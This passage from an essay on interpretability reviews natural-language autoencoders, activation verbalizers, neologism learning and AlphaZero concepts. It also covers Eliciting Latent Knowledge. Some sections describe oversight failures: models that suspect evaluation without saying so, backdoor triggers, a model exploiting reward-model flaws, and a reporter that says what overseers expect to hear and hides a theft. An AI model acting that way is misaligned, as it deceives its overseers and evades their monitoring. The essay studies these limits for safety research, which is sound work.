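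Activation oracles do better on this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the shuffled facts and gave their oracles activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracles for openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without the training, and an oracle for Haiku reached 35%. Neither the sentence nor the oracle's training contained the answers, so some of the target's knowledge must have come through. Most of it did not, since the open models themselves answered over 80% of direct questions about these people. (They did little better than guessing when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no ones, so the knowledge may not have been stored very securely.)

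A description that only repeats the input can still be useful, depending on what someone wants to know. If the notes mention chemotherapy, someone might want to know whether a late layer of the model still represents it, which they can't learn from the notes. But a verbalizer can help only if it would omit the chemotherapy when the activations no longer represent it. One that fills gaps with plausible guesses would mention it either way.

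The same uncertainty affects the use of autoencoders to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if the autoencoder's description of any of them indicated a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of the responses in 10 of 16 sets of test questions, and in 7 of those 10 sets the model never wrote that it might be facing a test.

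Some of the flagged descriptions named the set of questions, which a verbalizer could have recognised from the content. The number of flagged descriptions rose when the researchers moved from real users' prompts to test questions, and tended to fall when they rewrote the questions to sound more natural, but both comparisons changed the text. In a third comparison, they kept the prompts the same and added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested. The number rose or fell as expected in all six sets they tried. This is the strongest evidence of the three, although steering may also change the response whose tokens are being described.

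The counts shouldn't be read as probabilities. With 50 descriptions per response, if one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, independently of the others, about 5% of responses would be flagged by chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). The autoencoder can also miss suspicion. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test.

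### Which activation it is, and what is true of it

A description can allow a good reconstruction of an activation without being true. The draft *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes two tasks for a reader. One is to identify which of several activations a description belongs to, and the other is to discriminate between true and false statements about a single activation. Overseeing a model requires discrimination, but the training rewards something closer to identification.

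To compare the two, Denamganaï took a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and let its reconstructor act as the judge. The judge turns a candidate description *c* into an activation and measures the angle between that and the real one:

score(*c*) = cos(*R*(*c*), *h*).

A smaller angle gives a higher score. Denamganaï first compared each description with descriptions of activations from eight other conversations. Across 40 conversations, the right description scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

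Then another language model rewrote the descriptions so that one claim became false and nearly every other word stayed the same. In one, "trademark" became "copyright". Many edits only swapped in near-synonyms, so Denamganaï kept those that a further model confirmed had changed the meaning, which left 35 conversations. For comparison, six other methods swapped a single word mechanically, with no guarantee that the result was false.

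| What the original competed against | Share of comparisons the original won |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of other activations | 100% |
| The same description with one false claim | 60.2% |
| The same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0–50.9% |

The loss makes such a result possible because it compares the rebuilt activation with a single target. Training never rewards the models for preferring a true description to a false one. The loss penalizes the verbalizer for a false detail only as much as that detail moves the reconstruction, and a small change of wording hardly moves it. Under the belief-matching criterion of Andreas and colleagues, however, "copyright" would make a translation worse, because the word would give a listener different beliefs.

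The geometry shows how small the cost is. The reconstructor already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moved its output by only 1.6 degrees, and almost at right angles to the existing error. For an exact right angle, the new error would satisfy

cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6°,

which gives 22.06 degrees. This agrees with the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for descriptions with one false claim. Rewording a description lightly without changing its meaning raised the error by 1.78 degrees, so the judge objected far more to a true description in new words than to a false one in the old words.

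Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that supports this explanation. They prepared two autoencoders for the same model, one with plausible descriptions and the other with implausible ones. After training, the two reconstructed activations almost equally well, with reconstruction fractions of 0.70 and 0.68. But a language model judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Plausible is not the same as true, but the result suggests that reconstruction training does little to remove bad claims present at the start.

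The 60.2% figure is very uncertain. Its standard error is 6.7 points and its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the data are compatible with guessing (50%) and also with being right nearly three times in four. If the true rate were 60.2%, a study would need about 120 conversations to have an 80% chance of ruling out guessing. The falsified descriptions lost somewhat more often than the mechanical swaps, which may reflect a weak signal. All of these results come from one autoencoder, which read one layer at a single position near the end of each conversation.

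Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true. Given how often verbalizers confabulate, some of the altered claims were probably false already, in which case the judge had to choose between two false statements. Suppose this happened with 30% of them and the original won half of those comparisons. The judge's success rate *d* on the rest would then satisfy

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × *d* = 60.2%,

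so *d* would be about 65%. The assumption may therefore make the autoencoder look worse than it is.

Denamganaï regards the reconstructor as a generous test, since it trained with the verbalizer and has access to the real activation, which no human overseer could read. But it may also be a poor test. In a different experiment, which altered words without deliberately changing the claims, a small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output picked out the original descriptions 90% of the time, whereas the angle identified them only 53% of the time. Nobody has yet tried this classifier on the false claims. A person reading the conversation could see at once that it was about trademarks, so the experiment with false claims does not show that human readers would fail. It tests whether the autoencoder adds evidence of its own, and that evidence was weak even for claims that anyone could check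 against the text.

### Rewarding true details

The loss doesn't penalise false details much, so one remedy is to penalise them directly. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to recover the input text from the activations of its last token. A separate model, which receives only the recovered text, answers any questions. A user can then check whether a wrong answer came from the recovered text or from the model that read it.

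For each activation, the first model writes eight candidate texts, which receive a score

*R* = 0.35*G* + 0.35*D* + 0.30*A*.

Here *G* measures whether the candidate preserves the gist, *D* whether it answers a question about a detail, and *A* how well its names and numbers match those in the original. Preference training then makes the better candidates more likely and the worse ones less likely.

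Suppose the original contains one name and two numbers. One candidate gets the gist and the name right, misses the detail, and adds a wrong number. Half of its names and numbers are correct, and it includes a third of those in the original. F1, the usual way of combining these proportions, gives *A* = 0.4 and a total of 0.47. A second candidate is the same but leaves out the wrong number. Its *A* is 0.5 and its total is 0.50, so leaving a number out scores higher than making one up.

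When a smaller model read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, preference training raised the overall score for gist and details from 0.389 to 0.624. The best alternative without this training scored 0.492. Training only on the preferred candidates, without contrasting them with the rejected ones, improved the score little.

The result that matters most to the hospital comes from 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. Activation oracles and two similar methods invented a false name for 87% to 99% of the patients. The method of Zhao and colleagues did so for 10%, and for 6% before preference training, so the training cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the other methods had to answer a question about the name, while this one only had to recover a text and could leave the name out. It gave the right name at most 3% of the time. After preference training, it identified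 the patient's sex correctly for 70% of patients, down from 96% and no better than answering without any activations. The score used in that training rewarded names and numbers but seldom tested for sex.

Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method with autoencoders, so it is unclear which produces fewer confabulations. Their method is also meant only to recover the input. It could show that an activation still contains information about the patient's chest pain, but it isn't designed to show what the model inferred from that information.

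### Describing what training changed

Another approach removes the input from the comparison. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, run the same prompt through a model before and after some additional training, subtract one list of activations from the other, and give the difference to the verbalizer:

Δ = *h*(after) − *h*(before).

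Both models have read the same text, so much of the text's contribution should cancel out. This makes it harder for a verbalizer to succeed by guessing from the input.

An autoencoder trains on whole activations, so it might not be able to describe the difference between two of them. The researchers first tested this with word arithmetic, as in "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen". They added and subtracted the activations of three words and checked whether the description of the result contained the fourth. At the best position, it did 80–87% of the time, depending on the model, and it almost never contained the subtracted word.

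The next test used models that conceal a secret word, with only neutral prompts. For most of these models, the autoencoder's descriptions of the difference named the word at one or more token positions. Success often depended on the position, and the best positions were before the user's prompt, when the model had not yet read any question. But some apparent successes were spurious. The descriptions contained the word "book" for nearly every model, including those with other secrets, so finding it for the model whose secret was "book" was weak evidence that the method had worked.

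Further training with a reward for naming the secret improved the results. For seven secrets not used in this training, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. The share naming another model's secret mostly stayed below 2%, so the verbalizer had not just learned to list common nouns. With Gemma 3 12B, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

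The method also did less well on broader changes. An automated investigator audited three models trained to give harmful financial, medical or sporting advice, and was graded from 1 to 5 on how well it worked out what had changed. It averaged 2.67 with an autoencoder, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with a method that needs no trained verbalizer. An investigator that could only talk to the models scored 1.80. Blasi Núñez and colleagues noticed that the autoencoder's descriptions usually began with the style and format of the text and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, so the investigator took the style to be the main finding. This emphasis probably comes from the summaries from which autoencoders learn to write.

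Subtraction also requires an earlier version of the model, and it can reveal only what changed. If the hospital's model had always confused two diseases, the difference would not show the mistake.

### What may not go into words

An autoencoder that explains 70% of the variation in activations leaves out 30%, and a property's share of the variation doesn't measure how much the property matters. A property that accounts for 1% could still push an output over a threshold.

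The verbalizer may be unable to express some of what is missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when it appears in a prompt. A model may be unable to put its own trigger into words even when methods that analyse its activations directly can detect it. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model might have the same limitation. The researchers do not know how common such inexpressible information is, and say that it has not been an obstacle in their audits so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because auditors who rely on descriptions would not notice what the descriptions omit.

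Other information may be expressible in words but absent from the activation someone chose to read. In one audit, Anthropic examined a version of Haiku that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. An autoencoder reading a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned those systems. One reading a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, though it mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Both autoencoders started as copies of the model, which had been trained on text about the flaws, so even the successful descriptions may come partly from what the verbalizer already knew. Denamganaï points out that information can also pass directly from one token to a later one and never appear in the single activation that the verbalizer describes.

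A description runs to about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. If a description doesn't mention a patient's chemotherapy, then, the model may have ignored it, represented it elsewhere, or represented it there in a form the verbalizer cannot express. An engineer could check for the last case by combining methods. If a probe can read the chemotherapy from the activation, and removing it changes which test the model suggests, but the descriptions never mention it, the verbalizer is failing to express it. More training might fix this because chemotherapy has a name, but it would not be enough for a property that no human word describes.

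## What if the network uses concepts people lack?

Suppose a pattern in the classifier's twelfth layer responds to an arrangement of cells that pathologists have no word for, and patching shows that the pattern affects the label. A search that starts from the doctor's concepts would miss it, and a verbalizer could describe it only with the nearest existing words. But the doctor might learn to recognise the arrangement from enough slides, and she could then name it.

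### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need many such names. They assume that people and machines divide the world differently, with some concepts belonging only to people and some only to machines. They expect even the shared concepts to differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name makes it easy to assume that the neuron always follows our concept of sentiment. A new name, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, would remind researchers to look for the differences.

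New words should also help explanations reach a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. The words that survive in a language fall between these extremes. New words can also be combined with existing ones. If people had a word for a model's concept of a good answer, they could ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short.

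One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words can convey anything. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be true, but reply that conversation would be hopeless if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. This concession weakens the claim in their title, because their remaining argument is only that existing words are inefficient. That is a good reason for the doctor to name an arrangement she sees every day, but not one she will see once. Whether some concepts can't be conveyed by any description, however long, is a separate question.

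### Teaching a model a word

A language model converts each token into an embedding before its first layer. To teach it a new word, Hewitt and colleagues change only the embedding of that word:

1. They add a token to the model's vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, such as a copy of an existing word's.
2. They write prompts that contain the new word. Each comes with a chosen response, which has the property they want the word to mean, and a rejected response, which lacks it.
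3. They adjust the embedding until the model favours the chosen responses.

In symbols, they look for the embedding *e* that minimises

average of *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻; *e*, θ),

where *x* is a prompt, *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are its chosen and rejected responses, θ stands for the model's existing weights, and *L* is lower the more the model prefers *y*⁺ to *y*⁻. Since θ stays fixed, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

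In two of their three demonstrations, they taught Gemma, a Google model, a new word for something people already understood. In one, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. On the test prompts, Gemma never met the length limits with "ensure" but often did with the new word. The other word meant that responses should be varied. When Gemma had to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, and its success rate after 100 guesses was about 20%. Guessing only those two numbers would succeed in two cases out of nine, or 22%, however many guesses were allowed. Random guessing would succeed 69% of the time after only ten guesses (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its success rate rose sharply.

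The third word was meant to carry a concept from the machine to people. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused, saying that hazardous ingredients are unsafe. This suggests that Gemma regards refusals as bad answers. That is informative, but the researchers could also see it directly in Gemma's scores, which often ranked refusals last. The word also had only a small effect. "Extremely good" responses scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, and "extremely not good" ones scored 3.2.

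### Asking a model to define its new words

A person can use a word to control a model without knowing what the word means. In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model what such words meant. They taught words for seven properties to a small version of Gemma 3, using 2,100 training examples for each, none of which contained a definition. The model nevertheless described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

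Such a definition might be a confabulation, so the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the effect it reproduced:

share of gap closed = (score with definition − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score).

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on one-sentence answers, asked Gemma for synonyms, and were surprised to find "lack" on the list. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and those in the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, had never seen the new word, but asking it for a "lack answer" also cut its median length, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to these models but not to people.

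They also asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini condense the answers into a longer description. The table shows the share of the gap that each closed.

| Property | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
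| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well, but the test measures only whether a description produces the behaviour, not whether a person would learn the word's meaning from it. The description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random string of characters. This made the model's answers worse than the examples it had learned from, yet few people would define "incorrect" that way. Gemini may also have inferred some of a word's properties from the style of Gemma's answers instead of their content. The researchers suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma may have used more often while answering the questionnaire.

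The synonyms are harder to interpret because they may reflect the embedding a word started from instead of the meaning it learned. The word for frequent use of "like" started from the embedding of "single", and the synonyms Gemma gave for it, "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", look like they were left over from that start. The word for flattery also started from "single", and its synonyms included "unrivaled" and "unique". Asking for an "unrivaled" answer did produce some flattery, closing 25% of the gap, so a leftover synonym can still affect the model's answers. Training the same word from several unrelated embeddings would show which synonyms belong to the learned meaning.

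People chose most of these properties, so the experiments mainly show that a model can learn a human concept and partly describe it. One later word came closer to a machine's concept. It stood for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer, and a person would struggle to recognise such answers by reading them. When the prompt contained the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had this property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. So a word can let people control a property that they can't recognise themselves.

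### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people concepts from the program AlphaZero without using words. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and came to play better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

To look for advanced ideas, the researchers took positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each, they compared the continuation that the stronger program preferred with inferior ones its search had considered. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and that it lay along a direction in the network's activations. They then looked for the *v* that minimises

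‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and inferior continuations, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in *v*, which favours directions that use few activations. A list of zeros would always satisfy the condition, so it doesn't count. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the preferred continuation, and (1, 2) and then (2, 3) in the inferior one. The direction (1, 0) qualifies because it gives the preferred continuation scores of 3 and 4, against 1 and 2 for the inferior one. The direction (0, 1) fails, with scores of 1 and 2 against 2 and 3. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

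This produced many candidate concepts, some of them familiar or specific to a single position, and two filters narrowed them down. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. An earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions exemplifying the concept trained on some of those positions and was then tested on others. The concept passed only if this version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

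The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if

error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

was positive however many directions they used, where the error is what remains after rebuilding *v* as well as possible from those directions. This removed another 27.1% of what was left, so out of 1,000 candidates about 17 would survive both filters.

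The novelty test provides only indirect evidence about what human players know. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so the test shows how human games differ from AlphaZero's as that network represents them. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but seldom get to use it, so the games can understate what the grandmaster knows.

### Four grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters took part in the study. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's move and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The percentages in the table are from Schut and colleagues, and the last column converts them to numbers of puzzles.

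| Grandmaster | Before | After | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four improving.

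The researchers compared the student network with one trained on random positions, but they also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions. So the gains might come from learning a particular concept, getting used to AlphaZero's style, or learning what kind of answer the test expected. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. But the scores may understate what was learned, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

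The grandmasters' comments make it more plausible that they learned something. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it, then retreated it to another square. One grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to that second square. AlphaZero's detour led the opponent to advance the pawn, which weakened the king's position and made a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained its purpose. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for that concept, but two of the four new ones.

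It is less clear whether the concept was new. Chess players already knew about provoking pawn moves, gaining space and restricting an opponent's pieces, and Schut and colleagues describe the concept in these terms. They suggest that AlphaZero may differ from human players mainly in when it treats an idea as relevant and how it combines ideas. One grandmaster apparently failed to learn another concept, in which AlphaZero put space and active pieces ahead of winning material or protecting its king. If most machine concepts are like this, people may already have words for them but need practice applying them in the right situations.

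### Teaching the listener first

People usually make an explanation understandable by simplifying it until it fits the listener's concepts. Ayonrinde proposes adding to those concepts instead, and calls this concept enrichment. The listener can learn new concepts from the model's representations before receiving the explanation (Pre-Explanation Learning), or learn them during the explanation (Mechanistic Socratic Explanation).

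For example, the doctor might first study 50 slides with the unnamed arrangement marked and practise until she can find it herself. When an engineer tells her that the arrangement raised a patient's score, she will know what to look for. Or the engineer could start with the patient's slide, ask her how it differs from a similar slide with a low score, and choose further slides to correct her guesses.

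Learning a concept beforehand makes sense if it will come up repeatedly. It also makes the doctor's understanding easier to check, because she can sort new slides before anyone tells her how the classifier used the pattern. A dialogue takes less preparation and can respond to her misunderstandings, but it gives both sides more chances to settle on a satisfying idea that the network doesn't use. The engineer would still have to confirm by intervention that the slides she picks out are the ones on which the pattern affects the label.

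### Will the concepts converge anyway?

This work might be unnecessary if models came to share our concepts as they improved. Hewitt and colleagues reject this possibility, but it has some evidence in its favour. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they improve because they all learn from data about the same world. They tested this by counting how many of each item's nearest neighbours two networks had in common. With pictures and their captions, better language models agreed more with vision models, but even the closest pair shared only about 16% of neighbours on average.

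Rishi Jha and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They trained a system to convert one model's text embeddings into another's without using any text that both models had embedded. The system learned to produce embeddings distributed like those of the second model, and to recover the originals when it converted them back. For some pairs of models, the cosine similarity between the converted embeddings and the second model's own embeddings of the same texts reached 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. This would hardly be possible if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways.

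Critics have questioned both the inference and the measurements. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, compared small networks that drew the same picture. One had evolved through a long series of human choices, while another was trained conventionally to reproduce the picture. Changing a single weight in the first network could open or close the mouth of the skull it drew, but similar changes in the second distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Networks can therefore produce the same output but be organised very differently inside, although these networks were tiny and each drew only one image.

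*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. After a correction for this, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations largely disappeared. Different networks still tended to place the same items close together, so the hypothesis may be right in a weaker form.

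Even strong convergence between models would not show that they converge on human concepts. Both Gemma and Gemini seem to respond to "lack" as if it meant brevity, but their agreement doesn't help a person understand the word that way. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about adversarial examples, where small changes to an input mean nothing to us but drastically alter a model's output. They add that the gap between human and machine concepts should widen when machines surpass us, because they can then do things we don't yet know how to do. This seems plausible for Go or chess, but a network could also surpass people by applying familiar concepts more accurately. The evidence on convergence gives an engineer some reason to expect that a concept found in one model will exist in another, but much less reason to expect that the doctor already has it.

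### Could people learn every important concept?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a machine's concept alien if it matters to the machine's behaviour and people could not understand it even with good explanations. A concept the doctor could learn from 50 slides is therefore not alien. They think research on internal mechanisms depends on Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that alien concepts are rare or unimportant. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak form is that they can understand most of what is important.

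The conjecture draws on the physicist David Deutsch's idea of universality. A universal computer can simulate any other computer, given enough time and memory. By analogy, a mind that was universal in its explanations could understand any other mind in its class, though it might need notes, tools and a lot of time. The strong form of the conjecture allows no important exceptions to this universality, while the weak form allows some.

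Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true or define the classes of complexity. The analogy gives only limited support, because a person who worked through every calculation by hand, as in Lipton's strict test of transparency, would simulate the network without necessarily understanding it. An argument for Explanatory Optimism would have to show that people can always find and grasp a useful explanation, which is more than simulation requires. The weak form also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained as a possibility, but, as with autoencoders, that share doesn't measure importance.

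The chess study supports optimism that people can learn some of a network's concepts. It can't show how common such concepts are, because the researchers kept only the small fraction that another network could learn. Failures are also hard to interpret. The grandmaster who did not learn to favour space over material saw only a few examples, and a player who saw a hundred might have learned it.

### Incommensurable ways of thinking

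Fazi (2021) is much less hopeful in *Beyond Human*. She argues that the abstractions of people and deep networks are incommensurable, meaning that no common standard exists for comparing them. In her example, a person might recognise a handwritten zero as an upright oval, while a network detects complicated patterns in a table of light and dark pixels. The network forms representations that no person would have formed. Fazi holds that two parties must share some experience for one to communicate its abstractions to the other, and that people and machines share none. She warns that researchers who open the black box may find nothing to translate.

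The term "incommensurability" comes from Greek mathematics, where two lengths are incommensurable if no unit measures both exactly. In 1962, the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied it to scientific theories that classify the world differently. Fazi wants a more radical version for machines, but like them, she denies that it makes comparison impossible. She thinks comparisons are necessary and will always be partial. She also borrows Kuhn's distinction between translating a term, which requires an equivalent in one's own language, and interpreting it, which only requires making it intelligible.

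This distinction makes Fazi's conclusion less bleak. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim mention the Dutch word "gezelligheid", roughly a sense of warmth and cosiness in company. English has no exact equivalent, but an English speaker can learn to use the word. The grandmasters may have done something similar with AlphaZero's plans. Fazi's argument is strong against the expectation that every pattern in a network has a ready-made human name, but much weaker if we are willing to teach new concepts.

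Her requirement of shared experience also seems too strong. AlphaZero has never felt the pressure of a tournament, and perhaps has no experience at all, but it shares the board, the rules and the aim of winning with a grandmaster. Someone who knows the game can therefore treat a move as evidence of a plan. The classifier and the doctor likewise respond to the same slides. This common subject matter gives an interpreter somewhere to start, though it doesn't ensure success.

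### Davidson on conceptual schemes

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argues against the idea of a completely alien way of thinking. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be one of several possible ways of dividing up the world. Davidson associates schemes with languages, so a wholly different scheme would be a language we could not translate at all. He then asks what would make such a language a scheme, and considers two answers.

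One answer is that a scheme organises the world or our experience of it. But organising something means arranging the things in it, as when someone organises a wardrobe. If speakers of a strange language organise familiar things, we can use those things to begin translating. We have no grounds for saying that they organise something unless we can identify what they organise.

On the other answer, a scheme fits the facts or the evidence. Davidson argues that this amounts to saying that its sentences are true, so a wholly alien scheme would be largely true but impossible to translate. He doubts that we can make sense of this, because our grasp of truth for a language depends on translation. For example, we explain what would make the French sentence "La neige est blanche" true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, we could not say what would make a sentence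 true, or why we should count the sounds as sentences.

Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that Davidson's argument makes what exists depend too much on what we can understand. In his example, people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine could not understand some of our theories, and by Davidson's reasoning they might conclude that those theories make no sense. We could be in the same position relative to some higher intelligence. This is a good objection to any proof that alien concepts cannot exist. But Davidson's argument is still persuasive about evidence, because we need some grasp of what a concept is about before we have reason to attribute it to anyone.

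The same holds for a network, although its activations are not sentences. Harding's conditions for representation all refer to some property that a pattern of activations represents. If an engineer could not connect a pattern with anything in the input or the world, she could still show that deleting it changed the output, but she would have no grounds for calling it a concept, even one that people lack.

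None of this rules out partial failures of translation. Davidson thought that we can interpret other people only by assuming that they are right about most things. Once we understand most of a language, we can notice that one word has no equivalent in ours and use the rest to explain it. His argument requires only enough common ground for interpretation to begin, so it doesn't show that every term has a short definition, or that a person could learn to apply every term by eye. A single pattern in the twelfth layer could remain obscure even if the engineer understood all the others.

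Davidson also denied that there is a sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. In his example, two people watch a ketch sail past, and one admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different position on each.) The speaker may have misjudged where the mast stands, or he may use "yawl" for boats we call ketches, and we can't tell which from the remark alone.

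The engineer faces the same choice. Suppose a pattern she has named "fused glands" is active on 95 slides that show fused glands and on 5 where the doctor sees separate ones. The network may have misclassified separate glands as fused, or the pattern may represent something else that usually accompanies fusion. If the five slides share a visible feature, the engineer can add it to other slides and see whether the pattern becomes active. If the doctor can see no shared feature, the engineer can use "fused glands" as an approximate name, provided she remembers the five exceptions.

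## How could anyone tell whether a translation is correct?

The engineer found five exceptions to the name "fused glands" because the doctor could look at the slides and judge for herself. Translation would be most useful where the network has picked up something that people have missed, but then nobody can check the translation against the facts in this way.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system protects a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage looks good to them. But footage can look good even if a thief has taken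 the diamond and put up a screen showing a picture of it.

The predictor would have to represent the thief's trick somehow to predict that footage correctly, so Christiano and colleagues say it "knows" that the diamond has gone. They don't formally define knowledge, but they suggest that one sign of it is a feature of the computation that reliably accompanies the theft and makes the predictions more accurate. This is close to Harding's conditions for representation. The knowledge is latent because it doesn't show in the footage.

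To elicit the predictor's knowledge, one could add another network, called a reporter, that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would answer these questions for simple cases, and training would reward the reporter for giving the same answers. This training could produce two quite different reporters.

A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault. A human simulator instead uses the plan and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

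| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Suppose the training set has 900 videos in which the diamond is safe and 100 of open theft. Both reporters answer all 1,000 questions correctly. Videos of the perfect screen can't help tell them apart, because the people labelling them would give the wrong answer. Even a few mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people label 10 of the thefts as "safe", the simulator can match all 1,000 labels by copying the mistakes, while the direct translator matches only 990.

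One remedy is to have one person operate the vault and try to fool a second person, the observer, and to use the operator's answers as labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. Training now penalizes a reporter that simulates this observer, because its answer differs from the operator's. But it doesn't penalize a reporter that simulates an ideally careful observer who checks all 100, even though that reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no person knows.

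### Why simplicity and speed may not help

Since both reporters fit the labels, one might choose the smaller one, using a penalty on size like the earlier one on long explanations. But this could select the direct translator for a small predictor and the simulator for a large one, where we need the translator more. The translator needs only a dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about vaults and thieves. That model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, but the dictionary may grow. For example, counting the people in a room is fairly easy if the predictor represents solid bodies, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million numbers to specify, and the dictionary takes 2 million for a small predictor but 50 million for a large one. The penalty would then select the translator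 only for the small predictor.

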